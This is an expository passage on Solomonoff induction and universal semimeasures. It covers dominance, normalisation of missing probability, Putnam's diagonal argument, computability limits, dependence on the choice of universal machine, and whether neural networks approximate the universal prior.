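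ξ(x) ≥ 2^-K(i)·ν_i(x)

The mixture ξ is itself on the list, because the list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. This is not circular, since one can construct ξ without knowing which program on the list approximates it. Hutter considers containing such a mixture the distinguishing property of the class, and the class of computable measures lacks it. Every computable measure is lower semicomputable, because one can compute its values with ever smaller margins of error and use the lower bounds as the rising estimates. So ξ dominates all the computable measures, although no program can list exactly those measures.

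### Coin flips as programs

Solomonoff had reached a universal prior by another route. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he published the basic ideas in a report in November 1960 and developed them in a two-part paper in 1964. One proposal in that paper was a mixture of all the computable measures, and Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff already noted that no program could compute it. Another was to treat the data as the output of a computer fed with random input. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Levin later made it precise. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010), the English translation of a 1971 dissertation, Levin recalls introducing "universal probability".

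The computer in question is a monotone machine. It reads bits from one tape and writes bits to another, moving in only one direction along each, so it can never take back a bit it has written. It may write forever, or it may fall silent after some finite output. If the input consists of fair coin flips, the output is random, and a machine T gives each string x the probability

λ_T(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all minimal inputs p for x

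Here |p| is the length of p. An input p is minimal for x if reading p makes the output begin with x but reading only part of p does not.

A simple example is a machine that reads fair coin flips as its input. If the first flip is 1, the machine writes 1s forever. If the first two flips are 01, it copies all later flips to the output. If they are 00, it writes a single 0 and then nothing more. The output begins with 0 if the input begins with 00, which has probability 1/4, or with 010, which has probability 1/8. So the machine gives the string 0 a probability of 3/8.

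A universal monotone machine first reads a self-delimiting code for a number i and then treats the rest of its input exactly as machine T_i would. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x. The flips spell out the code for i with probability 2^-L(i), where L(i) is the length of that code, and from then on the output begins with x with probability λ_Ti(x). Adding over all machines gives

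M(x) = 2^-L(1)·λ_T1(x) + 2^-L(2)·λ_T2(x) + …

M is therefore also a mixture, in which the coin flips choose the member, so it dominates every member. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, makes the argument with a single program. If a program g of |g| bits makes the universal machine simulate another machine, the random input begins with g with probability 2^-|g|. M therefore gives every string at least 2^-|g| times the probability that the simulated machine gives it.

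The members of this mixture are again the lower semicomputable semimeasures. One can approximate any λ_T(x) from below by running T on more and more inputs and adding up the probabilities of those that make its output begin with x. Conversely, the table from Levin's construction yields a machine for any such semimeasure ν. Whenever the value of a string x rises, one reserves unused input strings whose total probability equals the increase, taking them from those already reserved for the string one bit shorter. The machine writes x when it reads one of the newly reserved strings. Its probabilities match ν except possibly at the empty string, which begins every output and so always gets probability 1, whereas ν(∅) may be lower.

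So M belongs to the class that ξ dominates, and, apart from the empty string, ξ belongs to the class that M dominates. The two therefore dominate each other, so they agree up to constant factors. Combining this with the inequality for ξ gives

M(x) ≥ c·2^-K(ρ)·ρ(x)

for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ. Here K(ρ) is the smallest K(i) among the places where ρ appears on the list. The constant c depends on the machines and the listing, but not on ρ or x.

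### What a 100-bit description costs

Suppose the shortest description of a forecaster ρ is 100 bits long, about the length of twelve characters of ordinary text. Ignoring the constant c, M assigns each string at least 2^-100 times the probability that ρ assigns it. Although this factor is less than 10^-30, M's total surprise exceeds ρ's by at most about 100 bits, on every sequence and at every length. Over a million symbols, that is at most about 0.0001 bits per symbol.

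If ρ gives probability 1 to each bit that occurs in a sequence, its surprise is 0 bits and M's total surprise is at most about 100 bits. The fair coin's surprise on the first million bits of the same sequence is a million bits. If ρ is instead the 75% coin and generates a million tosses, its surprise is about 811,000 bits, and M's is at most about 100 bits more.

The bound is useful only for sequences much longer than the description. Hay expects the necessary lengths to be more like a million bits than astronomically large. Hay thinks next week's weather would be too short a sequence, but temperature and pressure readings from across a country would probably be long enough.

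### Probability that goes missing

The toy machine gives the following probabilities to strings of one and two bits. The last column applies a correction of Solomonoff's.

| String | Minimal inputs | Probability | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00, 010 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1, 011 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 00 | 0100 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 01 | 0101 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 10 | 0110 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 1, 0111 | 9/16 | 9/16 |

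The string 0 has probability 3/8, but 00 and 01 together have only 1/8. The difference of 1/4 is the probability that the input begins with 00, in which case the machine writes a 0 and then writes nothing more. After a 0, each value of the next bit has probability 1/6, which leaves 2/3 unassigned.

A universal machine loses some probability after every string, because some program writes exactly that string and stops. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) calculate a minimum for this loss in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Any program p whose output begins with x can be prefixed with an instruction to run p until it has written |x| bits and then stop. The instruction takes K(|x|) bits to specify where to stop, plus a fixed number of other bits. The share of M(x) lost immediately after x is therefore at least a constant times 2^-K(|x|). This share can still be noticeable after a billion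 bits, because the number one billion has a short description.

Solomonoff's correction, called normalisation, divides each pair of predictions by their sum so that they add up to 1. The normalised version M′ starts with M′(∅) = 1 and continues with

M′(xb) = M′(x) · M(xb) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) )

where b is the next bit. In the toy example, the predictions of 1/6 and 1/6 after a 0 become 1/2 and 1/2, which triples the probabilities of 00 and 01. The trimming that Bienvenu and colleagues describe does the opposite, lowering the probability of 0 from 3/8 to 1/8 so that it matches the total for its extensions.

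Normalising never lowers the probability of a string. The divisor M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x), so M′ gives each next bit at least as high a conditional probability as M does. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a string gives M′(x) ≥ M(x). Therefore, if M dominates a measure or semimeasure on strings, M′ also dominates it, with at least as large a constant.

But M′ is not lower semicomputable. Every lower semicomputable measure is computable, and no computable measure dominates all the computable ones, as M′ does. The estimates of M′ can go down as well as up. Suppose the current unnormalized estimates for x0 and x1 are both 0.2, so each has half of the total. If the estimate for x1 then rises to 0.6, the share of x0 falls to a quarter. The estimates of M′ still converge, so M′ is limit-computable.

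### What the missing probability means

Campbell argues that the missing probability, which Solomonoff regarded as a fault to correct, is a useful prediction. For example, suppose a black box of unknown origin stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. At any point it may stamp a 0, a 1, or nothing ever again. If M gives the next 0 and the next 1 a combined probability of 0.9, Campbell proposes to give the other 0.1 to the possibility that the box has finished.

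On this reading, M has an advantage over M′ because it satisfies strong dominance, which also covers the event that a sequence stops at a given point. M′ gives every such event probability 0. Campbell adds that no real process runs forever, and cites Chris Wallace's example of a process that prints data about the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to predict that ending. Campbell also objects that there are several ways to normalise and no compelling reason to prefer one. According to a result of Robert Solovay's, each of them has an unbounded effect on relative probabilities along some sequence.

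Sterkenburg doubts the reading because the theory is supposed to cover every prediction problem by encoding it in bits, and the ending could be encoded too, for instance by writing each symbol as two bits and reserving the pair 11 for "finished". Sterkenburg thinks semimeasures are mainly a formal necessity, because they allow a class to contain an element that dominates the whole class.

This dispute matters little for forecasting a sequence that does continue, because M′ keeps M's ceilings on strings. It matters more for an agent that chooses actions. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the missing probability in AIXI's model of its environment as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no further observations and take no further actions. They prove that, for an agent maximizing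 expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it never leaves and in which its reward is always 0.

This makes the agent's behaviour depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive, but seeks it if they are all negative, because 0 is then the best available outcome. With true measures, adding the same amount to every reward would not change which policy is best.

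Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along its actual history tends to zero, even if the real risk does not. Suppose each step carries a 1/2 chance of death. The agent compares this hypothesis with its normalised version, which is the same except that death never occurs. After the agent survives ten steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen by a factor of 1,024. The agent only has evidence from histories in which it survived, but it can still regard an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, as deadly.

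Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may instead reflect a defect in a predictor that has stopped producing predictions, or ignorance about what comes next. Their example shows how much the interpretation can matter. In each round, action 1 earns a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance of earning 2 and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward for that round. Rewards in round t are weighted by 2^-t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should prefer action 1. But if the agent normalised its model of the environment first, it would ignore the risk of the interaction ending, calculate that action 2 is worth 2, and choose it.

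A forecaster may not need semimeasures if the aim is only to converge on the right predictions whenever a computable measure generates the data. Sterkenburg points out that a mixture of all the computable measures also does this, and it is a true measure. Assuming that the data come from a computable measure is also more natural than assuming that they come from a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which allows the data to stop. It is then unclear what it means for a predictor's forecasts to converge. The advantage of M is that it is lower semicomputable, while a mixture of just the computable measures is not. This matters less for forecasting, because a forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and Sterkenburg proves that these ratios are not lower semicomputable.

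### Which dominating semimeasures come from machines

Wood and colleagues prove that Levin's mixtures and Solomonoff's machines produce exactly the same class of semimeasures, not just the same class up to constants, apart from the value on the empty string. The formula for M shows that every universal machine yields a mixture with positive weights over all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. For the converse, they start from any such mixture whose weights are lower semicomputable and build a machine for it. As the estimate of a weight rises, they split each increase into powers of 1/2 and assign the corresponding entry in the mixture a new codeword for each piece, with k bits for a piece of size 2^-k. A weight of 5/8, for example, could become one codeword of 1 bit and another of 3 bits. The coin flips then select each entry with probability exactly equal to its weight.

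Sterkenburg found a gap in this proof. The machines in the construction generate all the right semimeasures, but different machines can generate the same semimeasure, so the list might leave out some machines. The definition of a universal machine requires a list of all of them. Inserting a universal machine at a place on the list where it generates the semimeasure needed there closes the gap.

Some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others but do not come from a universal machine in this way. Wood and colleagues start from any dominating semimeasure δ, give the strings 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, and give every longer string half of what δ gives it. The result still dominates the whole class, because its surprise at any string is at most 1 bit more than δ's. But it loses no probability after the empty string, whereas a semimeasure built from a universal machine loses some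 after every string. Sterkenburg's example agrees with the fair coin on all strings up to some length n. One way to build it is to give each longer string 2^-n times its probability under ξ, which adds at most n bits to the ceilings.

Sterkenburg proves that any computable measure can also replace the fair coin in Solomonoff's definition, provided that it gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. The resulting class of semimeasures is the same as long as the input measure gives positive probability to each machine's code. For instance, with a coin that lands on one side 75% of the time, a machine could read the flips in pairs, treat 10 as a 1 and 01 as a 0, and skip 00 and 11. The two pairs it keeps are equally likely, so the machine obtains fair flips.

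Solomonoff supported the definition by appealing to the principle of indifference, because fair coin flips make all inputs of the same length equally probable. He also appealed to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, because fair flips make shorter inputs more probable. Sterkenburg argues that neither argument can rely on the fair coin, since some input measures that lack these properties yield the same semimeasures.

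The weights of a universal mixture are just as flexible. Suppose someone mixes the list ν1, ν2, … with weights W(i) that shrink much faster than 2^-K(i). The list includes Levin's mixture ξ as some entry k, with positive weight W(k). Replacing that entry with the weighted sum that defines ξ adds W(k)·2^-K(i) to the weight of each ν_i without changing any probability. The same semimeasure can therefore also be written with weights that are at least a constant multiple of 2^-K(i). Hutter had argued that the weights 2^-K(i) are optimal among universal mixtures. Sterkenburg calls that optimality "meaningless", because one can write every universal mixture with weights at least that good, up to a constant factor.

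## Limits set by computability and by the choice of machine

The universal semimeasure M dominates every computable measure, but no program can calculate its values to within a chosen margin. A different construction would not help, because every computable predictor falls behind some other computable predictor by about one bit in every round.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive reasoning. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam demanded that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself, but no method meets both demands.

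Take any computable measure ν and build a sequence D one bit at a time. In each round, calculate the probabilities that ν gives to 0 and 1 after the bits chosen so far. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. Make that bit the next bit of D, choosing 0 if there is a tie. After n rounds,

ν(first n bits of D) ≤ 2^-n

so ν's total surprise is at least n bits. But these instructions amount to a program for D, so the measure that puts all its probability on D is computable too, and its surprise is always 0. Since 2^-n eventually drops below any positive c, ν does not dominate this measure.

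For Laplace's rule, D is 010101…. The rule gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities at the start, so D begins with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of only 1/3, so the next bit is 1. This makes the probabilities equal again, and the pattern repeats. After a hundred bits, the rule's total surprise is 103 bits, even though the sequence is easy to predict.

One can repair the rule by mixing it equally with the forecaster that is certain of 010101…. The mixture's total surprise is never more than 1 bit above that forecaster's. But the mixture is also computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence, which begins 1001010. Any further repair of this kind is computable too, and so has a diagonal sequence as well.

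The proof needs one refinement, because a program may be able to compute ν's probabilities only to within a margin of error, and so cannot always tell whether one is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, calculates each forecast to within 1/6 and picks the bit with the lower estimated probability. That bit's true probability is below 2/3, so ν's surprise is at least 0.585 bits. Tighter margins bring this minimum closer to 1 bit. With margins of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on for successive bits, ν's total surprise over n bits is always more than n − 1 bits.

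Leshem also uses the construction to show that a computable predictor can't even match every computable rival's error rate in the long run. If the predictor guesses at random according to its probabilities, it makes at least N/3 errors on average in N rounds, while the rival in the construction makes none.

M's surprise stays bounded on every computable sequence only because no program can carry out the diagonal construction against M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this construction to prove that M is uncomputable. If a program could calculate M, then M's diagonal sequence would be computable, and by dominance M's surprise on it would be bounded. This is a contradiction, because the construction makes M's surprise at least n bits after n rounds.

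### Which classes contain a dominating element

Hutter's classification shows how far one has to relax computability before domination becomes possible. It distinguishes measures whose values a program can calculate exactly, as fractions, from those whose values it can only approximate, though to any desired accuracy. This distinction doesn't affect whether domination is possible, so the table below combines both kinds under "computable".

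| Dominating element taken from | Dominates all computable measures? | Dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | Dominates all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measures or semimeasures | No (case 3) | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | Yes (case 1) | No |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | Yes | Yes | No (case 4) |
| Limit-computable measures | Yes | Yes (case 2) | No |

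The answers in the first and last columns stay the same if one replaces "measures" with "semimeasures".

Only the four numbered entries need separate proofs, because the others follow from them by inclusions between the classes. Levin's mixture proves case 1. Normalising that mixture gives a true measure that is limit-computable and at least as large on every string, which proves case 2. Putnam's argument proves case 3. It also works for semimeasures, because the two probabilities then add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is still 1/2 or less.

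Hutter proves case 4 by repeating the argument for case 3 with a computer that has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever halt. With the oracle, a program can calculate any limit-computable function to within a chosen margin. Suppose the estimates of some value have reached 0.62. The program asks the oracle whether a search through the later estimates for one that differs from 0.62 by more than 0.01 would ever halt. If not, 0.62 is accurate to within 0.01. If so, the program moves on to a later estimate and asks again.

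The converse also holds. A program without the oracle can guess that any computation still running after t steps will never halt. For any one calculation, all the guesses are correct once t is large enough, so the results converge.

Putnam's construction works unchanged when both the predictor and the builder of the sequence can consult the oracle, so every limit-computable semimeasure falls one bit further behind in each round on some limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg notes that stronger oracles don't help, because the same diagonal arguments apply at every level.

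The lower semicomputable semimeasures are therefore the largest class in the table that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate. Larger classes with this property exist outside the table. Suppose a limit-computable ρ dominates some class. By case 4, there is a limit-computable measure μ that ρ does not dominate. The even mixture of ρ and μ is still limit-computable and dominates both the class and μ. Adding μ therefore always gives a larger class with the same property, so no largest one exists. Hutter mentions that Jürgen Schmidhuber found a natural class larger than Levin's that also contains an element dominating all the others.

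### Forecasts with no known margin of error

A program can approximate M's values from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two such values, M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of this ratio can fall as well as rise, as with the normalised version of M. They still converge because M(x) is positive, so M's forecasts are limit-computable.

No program can approximate M's forecasts with estimates that only rise, as Leike and Hutter proved in 2015. Sterkenburg later gave a shorter proof. If such a program existed, we could run it on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, in parallel, until its estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2 for one of them. The search would succeed because the sequence 1111… is computable, so M's total surprise on it is finite and M's forecasts for the next 1 must approach certainty. Because the estimates only rise, M's true forecast for another 1 after the string found would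 also exceed 1/2.

We then put a 0 there instead and repeat the search, extending the resulting string with more and more 1s. By the same reasoning, each search succeeds. The result is a sequence such as 1110111110110…, with infinitely many 0s, each of which M gave a probability below 1/2. Each 0 adds more than 1 bit to M's total surprise, so the total is infinite. But a program can carry out these searches, so the sequence is computable, and by dominance the total must be finite. The supposed program therefore cannot exist.

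In the original proof, Leike and Hutter instead start from a known sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, but M's probability for the repeats does not converge to 1. They define a semimeasure that copies M's forecasts for the first bit of each pair and gives probability 1 to the second repeating it. If M's forecasts were lower semicomputable, this semimeasure would be too, and M would dominate it. But the ratio of this semimeasure's probability for the sequence to M's grows with each badly predicted repeat, without bound, so M does not dominate it.

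Trimming removes M's missing probability by discarding every program that stops writing at some point, but this makes the calculation even harder. A program might run another open-ended search before writing each new bit, so nobody watching it can know whether it will stop writing. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, the trimmed version of M is not even limit-computable.

A limit-computable function has an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has. Suppose that after an hour the programs found so far give x1 a probability of 0.0003 and x0 a probability of 0.0001. The normalised forecast for a 1 is then 75%. If a ten-bit program that has been running all this time now outputs x0, it adds 2^-10, or about 0.001, to the probability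 of x0, and the forecast for a 1 drops to 22%.

Sterkenburg points out that anyone who must announce a forecast by a deadline needs a rule for when to stop calculating. If a program can follow the rule, the resulting forecasts are computable, and Putnam's argument applies to them. If no program can follow it, it is misleading to say that computable approximation brings M within reach. Each of the rising estimates of M(x) does give an upper bound, in bits, on M's total surprise on the data so far, but it gives no error margin for the next forecast.

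### What the choice of machine changes

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own M. Let U and V be two of them. If a program of t bits makes U behave like V, then

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-t · M_V(x) for every x

so M_U's surprise is never more than t bits above M_V's. Such a program, a translator, also exists in the other direction, though its length may be very different.

For two fixed machines, the translators' lengths are constants, so they add almost nothing per symbol over a long enough string. But someone who chooses a machine after seeing the string can make the difference in surprise as large as they like. Let s be a random-looking string of a million bits, with a surprise of about a million bits under M_U. Let V be a machine that writes s if its first input bit is 1, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to U. V is universal, and M_V gives s a surprise of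 at most 1 bit. The dominance bound still holds, because a translator that makes U behave like V has to contain s and is therefore about a million bits long. In the other direction, the surprise under M_V exceeds the surprise under M_U by at most 1 bit on any string.

The choice of machine also affects simple predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what to expect after a run of 0s. Most people would expect another 0, and in an ordinary programming language the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. But let V write ten 0s followed by endless 1s if its first input bit is 1, and otherwise behave like U. Suppose M_U gives ten 0s a probability of 1/10 and the next 0 a probability of 90%. Then after ten 0s, M_V gives a 1 a probability of at least 91%.

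If the eleventh bit is a 0, the odd program is ruled out. M_V's total surprise is then exactly 1 bit more than M_U's, and the two agree on every later forecast. With a longer translator, there can be more rounds like this one, and they can come at any time.

Neth connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green looks simpler only in a language that has a basic word for green and not for grue. Similarly, what counts as basic differs between universal machines.

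### Neth's dilemma

The usual answer to this objection is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. Since M_U and M_V dominate each other, each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that, with probability 1 under either of them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero. (There are exceptional sequences. Sterkenburg reports that for each pair of such predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come together.)

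The usual answer to the objection that M is uncomputable is to use a computable approximation, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that a defender of Solomonoff induction cannot combine this answer with an appeal to convergence. A computable approximation p gives probability 0 to its own diagonal sequence, and a second approximation q may give that sequence positive probability. In that case q is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

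As a simple example, let p be Laplace's rule and let q be an even mixture of p and the forecaster that is certain of 010101…. Then q gives that sequence probability at least 1/2. If the sequence occurs, q's probability that the alternation will continue forever approaches 1, while p still gives this probability 0 and forecasts the next bit with probabilities close to 1/2. The largest difference between their probabilities for a future event therefore tends to 1, the maximum. By a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that Neth cites, q must give positive probability to such polarisation whenever q is not absolutely continuous with respect to p.

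Admitting only approximations that assign probability 0 to the same events would rule out some computable sequences in advance under all of them, but M was meant to require no assumption about the world beyond computability. Choosing one natural machine would not guarantee eventual agreement either, because predictions from different approximations of the same M can also differ forever.

Neth considers the objection that someone could adopt M as their real prior and use the approximations only to calculate and report it, as we use 3.14159 for π. Disagreement between two approximations would then be harmless. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, but grants that what makes a prior an agent's own is a difficult question. The comparison with π also fails because we know how far 3.14159 is from π, whereas nobody can put an error margin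 on an estimate of M's forecasts.

Two forecasters who are worried about each other's approximations can both switch to an even mixture of the two, whose total log loss is never more than 1 bit above that of either. The dilemma therefore does not show that any particular pair of approximations must disagree. But no computable mixture has such a bound against every computable approximation someone might propose.

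### M as an ideal to approximate

Solomonoff thought that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, an unattainable ideal can still guide people who build predictors, as an ideal of perfect rationality might guide someone with limited time and memory.

One way to approximate the universal semimeasure is to train neural networks on log loss. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν drawn with probability w(ν). The sequences then follow the mixture ξ with those weights, and by the information inequality ξ has the lowest expected surprise on them. A network that learned perfectly would therefore predict as ξ does, reweighting the sources as the bits come in. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed generating such data by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time that one could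 gradually relax. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) argued that large models trained on log loss make it possible to bypass the uncomputable prior.

Later work both develops and questions this idea. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, apply it to language models. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, interpret training on log loss as learning to compress data by approximating a Bayesian mixture. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposing position in its title. A low log loss is not enough to show that a model approximates Solomonoff induction, because a model can predict its training distribution well without weighting programs by their length.

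Even a network that comes very close to ξ on average need not keep ξ's guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose expected surprise, on data drawn from ξ, exceeds ξ's own by at most η bits in total. If one averages over sources drawn with their weights in ξ, the expected excess of ρ over ξ is still at most η bits. For one particular source μ with weight w, however, their bound on ρ's expected excess over μ is about

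1.58 · ( log2(1/w) + η/w )

The first term resembles the ordinary dominance bound. The second can be very large, and Li and Teng show that it is unavoidable. Choose a computable sequence and a prefix of it to which ξ assigns a tiny probability q. Let ρ agree with ξ everywhere except in the N rounds after this prefix, where it forecasts 1/2. Data from ξ reach those rounds with probability only q, so the change raises the expected loss under ξ by at most qN bits. On the chosen sequence, ρ has a loss of one bit in each of the N rounds.

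With η = 0.01 and q = 2^-20, N can be 10,485, so the average loss can be only a hundredth of a bit even when the surprise on one sequence is more than ten thousand bits. If rare sources matter, one can give them a larger share of the training data. When a family of sources makes up a tenth of the data, the corresponding term for its average error is of order 10η, however rare the family was before.

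The choice of machine is an even bigger problem here. When a predictor is trained on one machine's mixture and tested on another's, Li and Teng's bound on the average extra error grows like c + 4^c·η, where c is the largest possible difference between the two machines in the length of a source's shortest program. For c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

Their theorem also implies that, for the full mixture over all computable measures, a predictor with finite η makes only a finite total squared error on every computable sequence. No computable predictor does this, by Putnam's argument, so η is infinite for every network and every program over an unlimited number of rounds. The calculations above apply to a fixed number of rounds, or to a mixture over a smaller class.

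Sterkenburg doubts that M gives any guidance as an ideal. For any computable predictor, one can choose resource limits and design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within them, which makes the predictor count as an approximation of M. The claim that machine learning is approaching M is then empty, because it would be true whatever methods the field had developed.

The advice to "approximate M" does not specify which M to approximate, or which approximations do better in the short run. And no approximation has the one property that justified M, its success on all computable patterns. Sterkenburg argues that the advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible in the prior. Li and Teng's η can rank some predictors as closer than others, but only after someone has fixed a machine.

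In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues found that a neural network with randomly chosen parameters is much more likely to compute functions with short descriptions. They measured description length with a version of Lempel–Ziv, a standard file-compression method. Sterkenburg considers this an interesting discovery about one particular bias, but thinks that calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior does nothing to answer the important question of what kinds of data it suits.

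### Mixtures that a program can run

A computable measure can dominate every measure in a class as long as the class is small enough for a program to list. One way to get such a class is to limit each program's running time. After n bits, program i has n² steps to produce its forecast, and if it has not given a probability by then, the forecast is set to 1/2. Every program then defines a computable measure, so there is no need to find out which programs work.

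A mixture can give the i-th of these measures the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights after the first N add up to 1/(N + 1), so the first N terms give the mixture's value for any string to within 1/(N + 1). The mixture is therefore computable, and its surprise at any string exceeds that of the i-th clocked program by at most log2(i(i + 1)) bits. It still has a diagonal sequence, on which its surprise grows without limit. No clocked program can give probability 1 to every bit of that sequence, because the mixture's surprise would then be bounded.

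Leshem works with a much larger class, the primitive recursive forecasters. These use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, so they always finish, although some take longer than the age of the universe. A program can recognise these forecasters from their text. The same approach works for any class that a program can list and evaluate, such as all forecasters that one can prove, in a fixed formal theory of arithmetic, to give an answer for every string. The mixture always lies outside the class. Leshem's mixture, for instance, is computable but not primitive recursive.

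To keep each round finite, Leshem brings in the members gradually, numbering them from 0 and admitting number e at round e(e + 1)/2. About 140 are active after ten thousand rounds. This still allows a fixed bound under log loss. Give half the weight to a fair coin from the start, and treat each absent member as agreeing with the mixture until it arrives. The mixture loses at most one bit more than the coin before then, so its excess over member e is at most

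e(e + 1)/2 + 1 + log2(1/w) bits

where w is that member's initial weight. With the other half of the weight divided in proportion to 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), this is about 5,065 bits for member 100, nearly all of it for the rounds that the member missed.

Leshem's own guarantee concerns expected errors, so its bound on extra errors grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the mixture makes at most about 5,365 more errors on average than member 10. No choice of weights can avoid this growth, for the same reason as with absolute loss in general.

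For many purposes, the smaller class is nearly as good. Leshem proves that some primitive recursive predictor achieves the lowest possible long-run error rate on typical data from any computable source that is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from one long sequence. The same result holds for the mixture.

A mixture can also outperform all its members. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run, while the error rate of a mixture of such forecasters, listed in a suitable order, tends to zero. The list includes lookup tables that contain longer and longer beginnings of the sequence. Each table is primitive recursive and eventually runs out, but the mixture can then rely on the next one. The order of the list, like the choice of a universal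 machine, can therefore contain a great deal of information about the data.

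## What Solomonoff induction gets from dominance

Solomonoff induction uses the ratio M(xb)/M(x) to predict that bit b will follow string x, where M is the universal semimeasure. Dominance limits how much M's total surprise can exceed that of any computable predictor. The main theorems about M's accuracy use this limit on total surprise to derive results about individual forecasts.

### Sequences that a program prints

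Suppose a 20-bit program makes the universal machine print a certain infinite sequence. The fair coin flips in the definition of M produce this program with probability 2^-20. M therefore gives every finite prefix of the sequence a probability of at least 2^-20, so its total surprise on the sequence never exceeds 20 bits.

Each time M assigns the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the total rises by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 20 times. A probability of 0.9 or less adds at least 0.152 bits, so it can occur at most 131 times. A probability of 1/1000 or less can occur at most twice.

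The monotone complexity of a sequence, written Km, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a finite string x, Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The program may continue printing after x, whereas for K it must output exactly x and halt. The program of length Km(x) contributes 2^-Km(x) to the sum that defines M(x), so M(x) ≥ 2^-Km(x).

Hutter derives a bound on squared errors from this. Let a_t be the probability that M gives to the true bit in round t. For any a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −(1/2)·ln a, so

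(1 − a_1)² + (1 − a_2)² + … ≤ (1/2)·ln 2·Km

For the 20-bit program, the right side is 6.93. Each forecast of 1/2 or less adds at least 1/4 to the sum, so this bound allows at most 27 such forecasts. Total surprise gives a tighter limit of 20, but the squared version has a close counterpart for random data.

An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero. M's forecasts for the true bit therefore approach certainty on every computable sequence, such as all 1s or the binary digits of π. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound for the sum of the plain errors 1 − a_t, which is at most ln 2 times the program's length, or about 13.9 for a 20-bit program. Someone who guesses each bit at random with M's probabilities would therefore fail to name the right bit fewer than 14 times on average over the whole infinite sequence.

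### Data from a random source

If a computable measure μ generates the data, even a forecaster who knows μ keeps incurring surprise, so the useful comparison is between M's forecasts and μ's. Let w be the constant with which M dominates μ, about 2^-K(μ). Let M_t(b) and μ_t(b) be the probabilities that M and μ give to the bit b in round t, given the earlier bits, and let E denote the average over the sequences that μ generates.

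The relative entropy in round t is the expected excess of M's surprise over μ's in that round:

d_t = μ_t(0)·ln( μ_t(0)/M_t(0) ) + μ_t(1)·ln( μ_t(1)/M_t(1) )

It uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as ln 2, or 0.693. By the chain rule, the ratios of the forecasts multiply along a string x of length n to μ(x)/M(x). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

E[d_1] + E[d_2] + … + E[d_n] = E[ ln( μ(x)/M(x) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w)

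The proof uses dominance only in the final inequality. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is at most 1/w for every string x, so its average logarithm is at most ln(1/w), however large n is.

Small relative entropy means that the forecasts are close. With two possible symbols, 2·(M_t(0) − μ_t(0))² is at most d_t, so

E[ (M_1(0) − μ_1(0))² ] + E[ (M_2(0) − μ_2(0))² ] + … ≤ (1/2)·ln(1/w)

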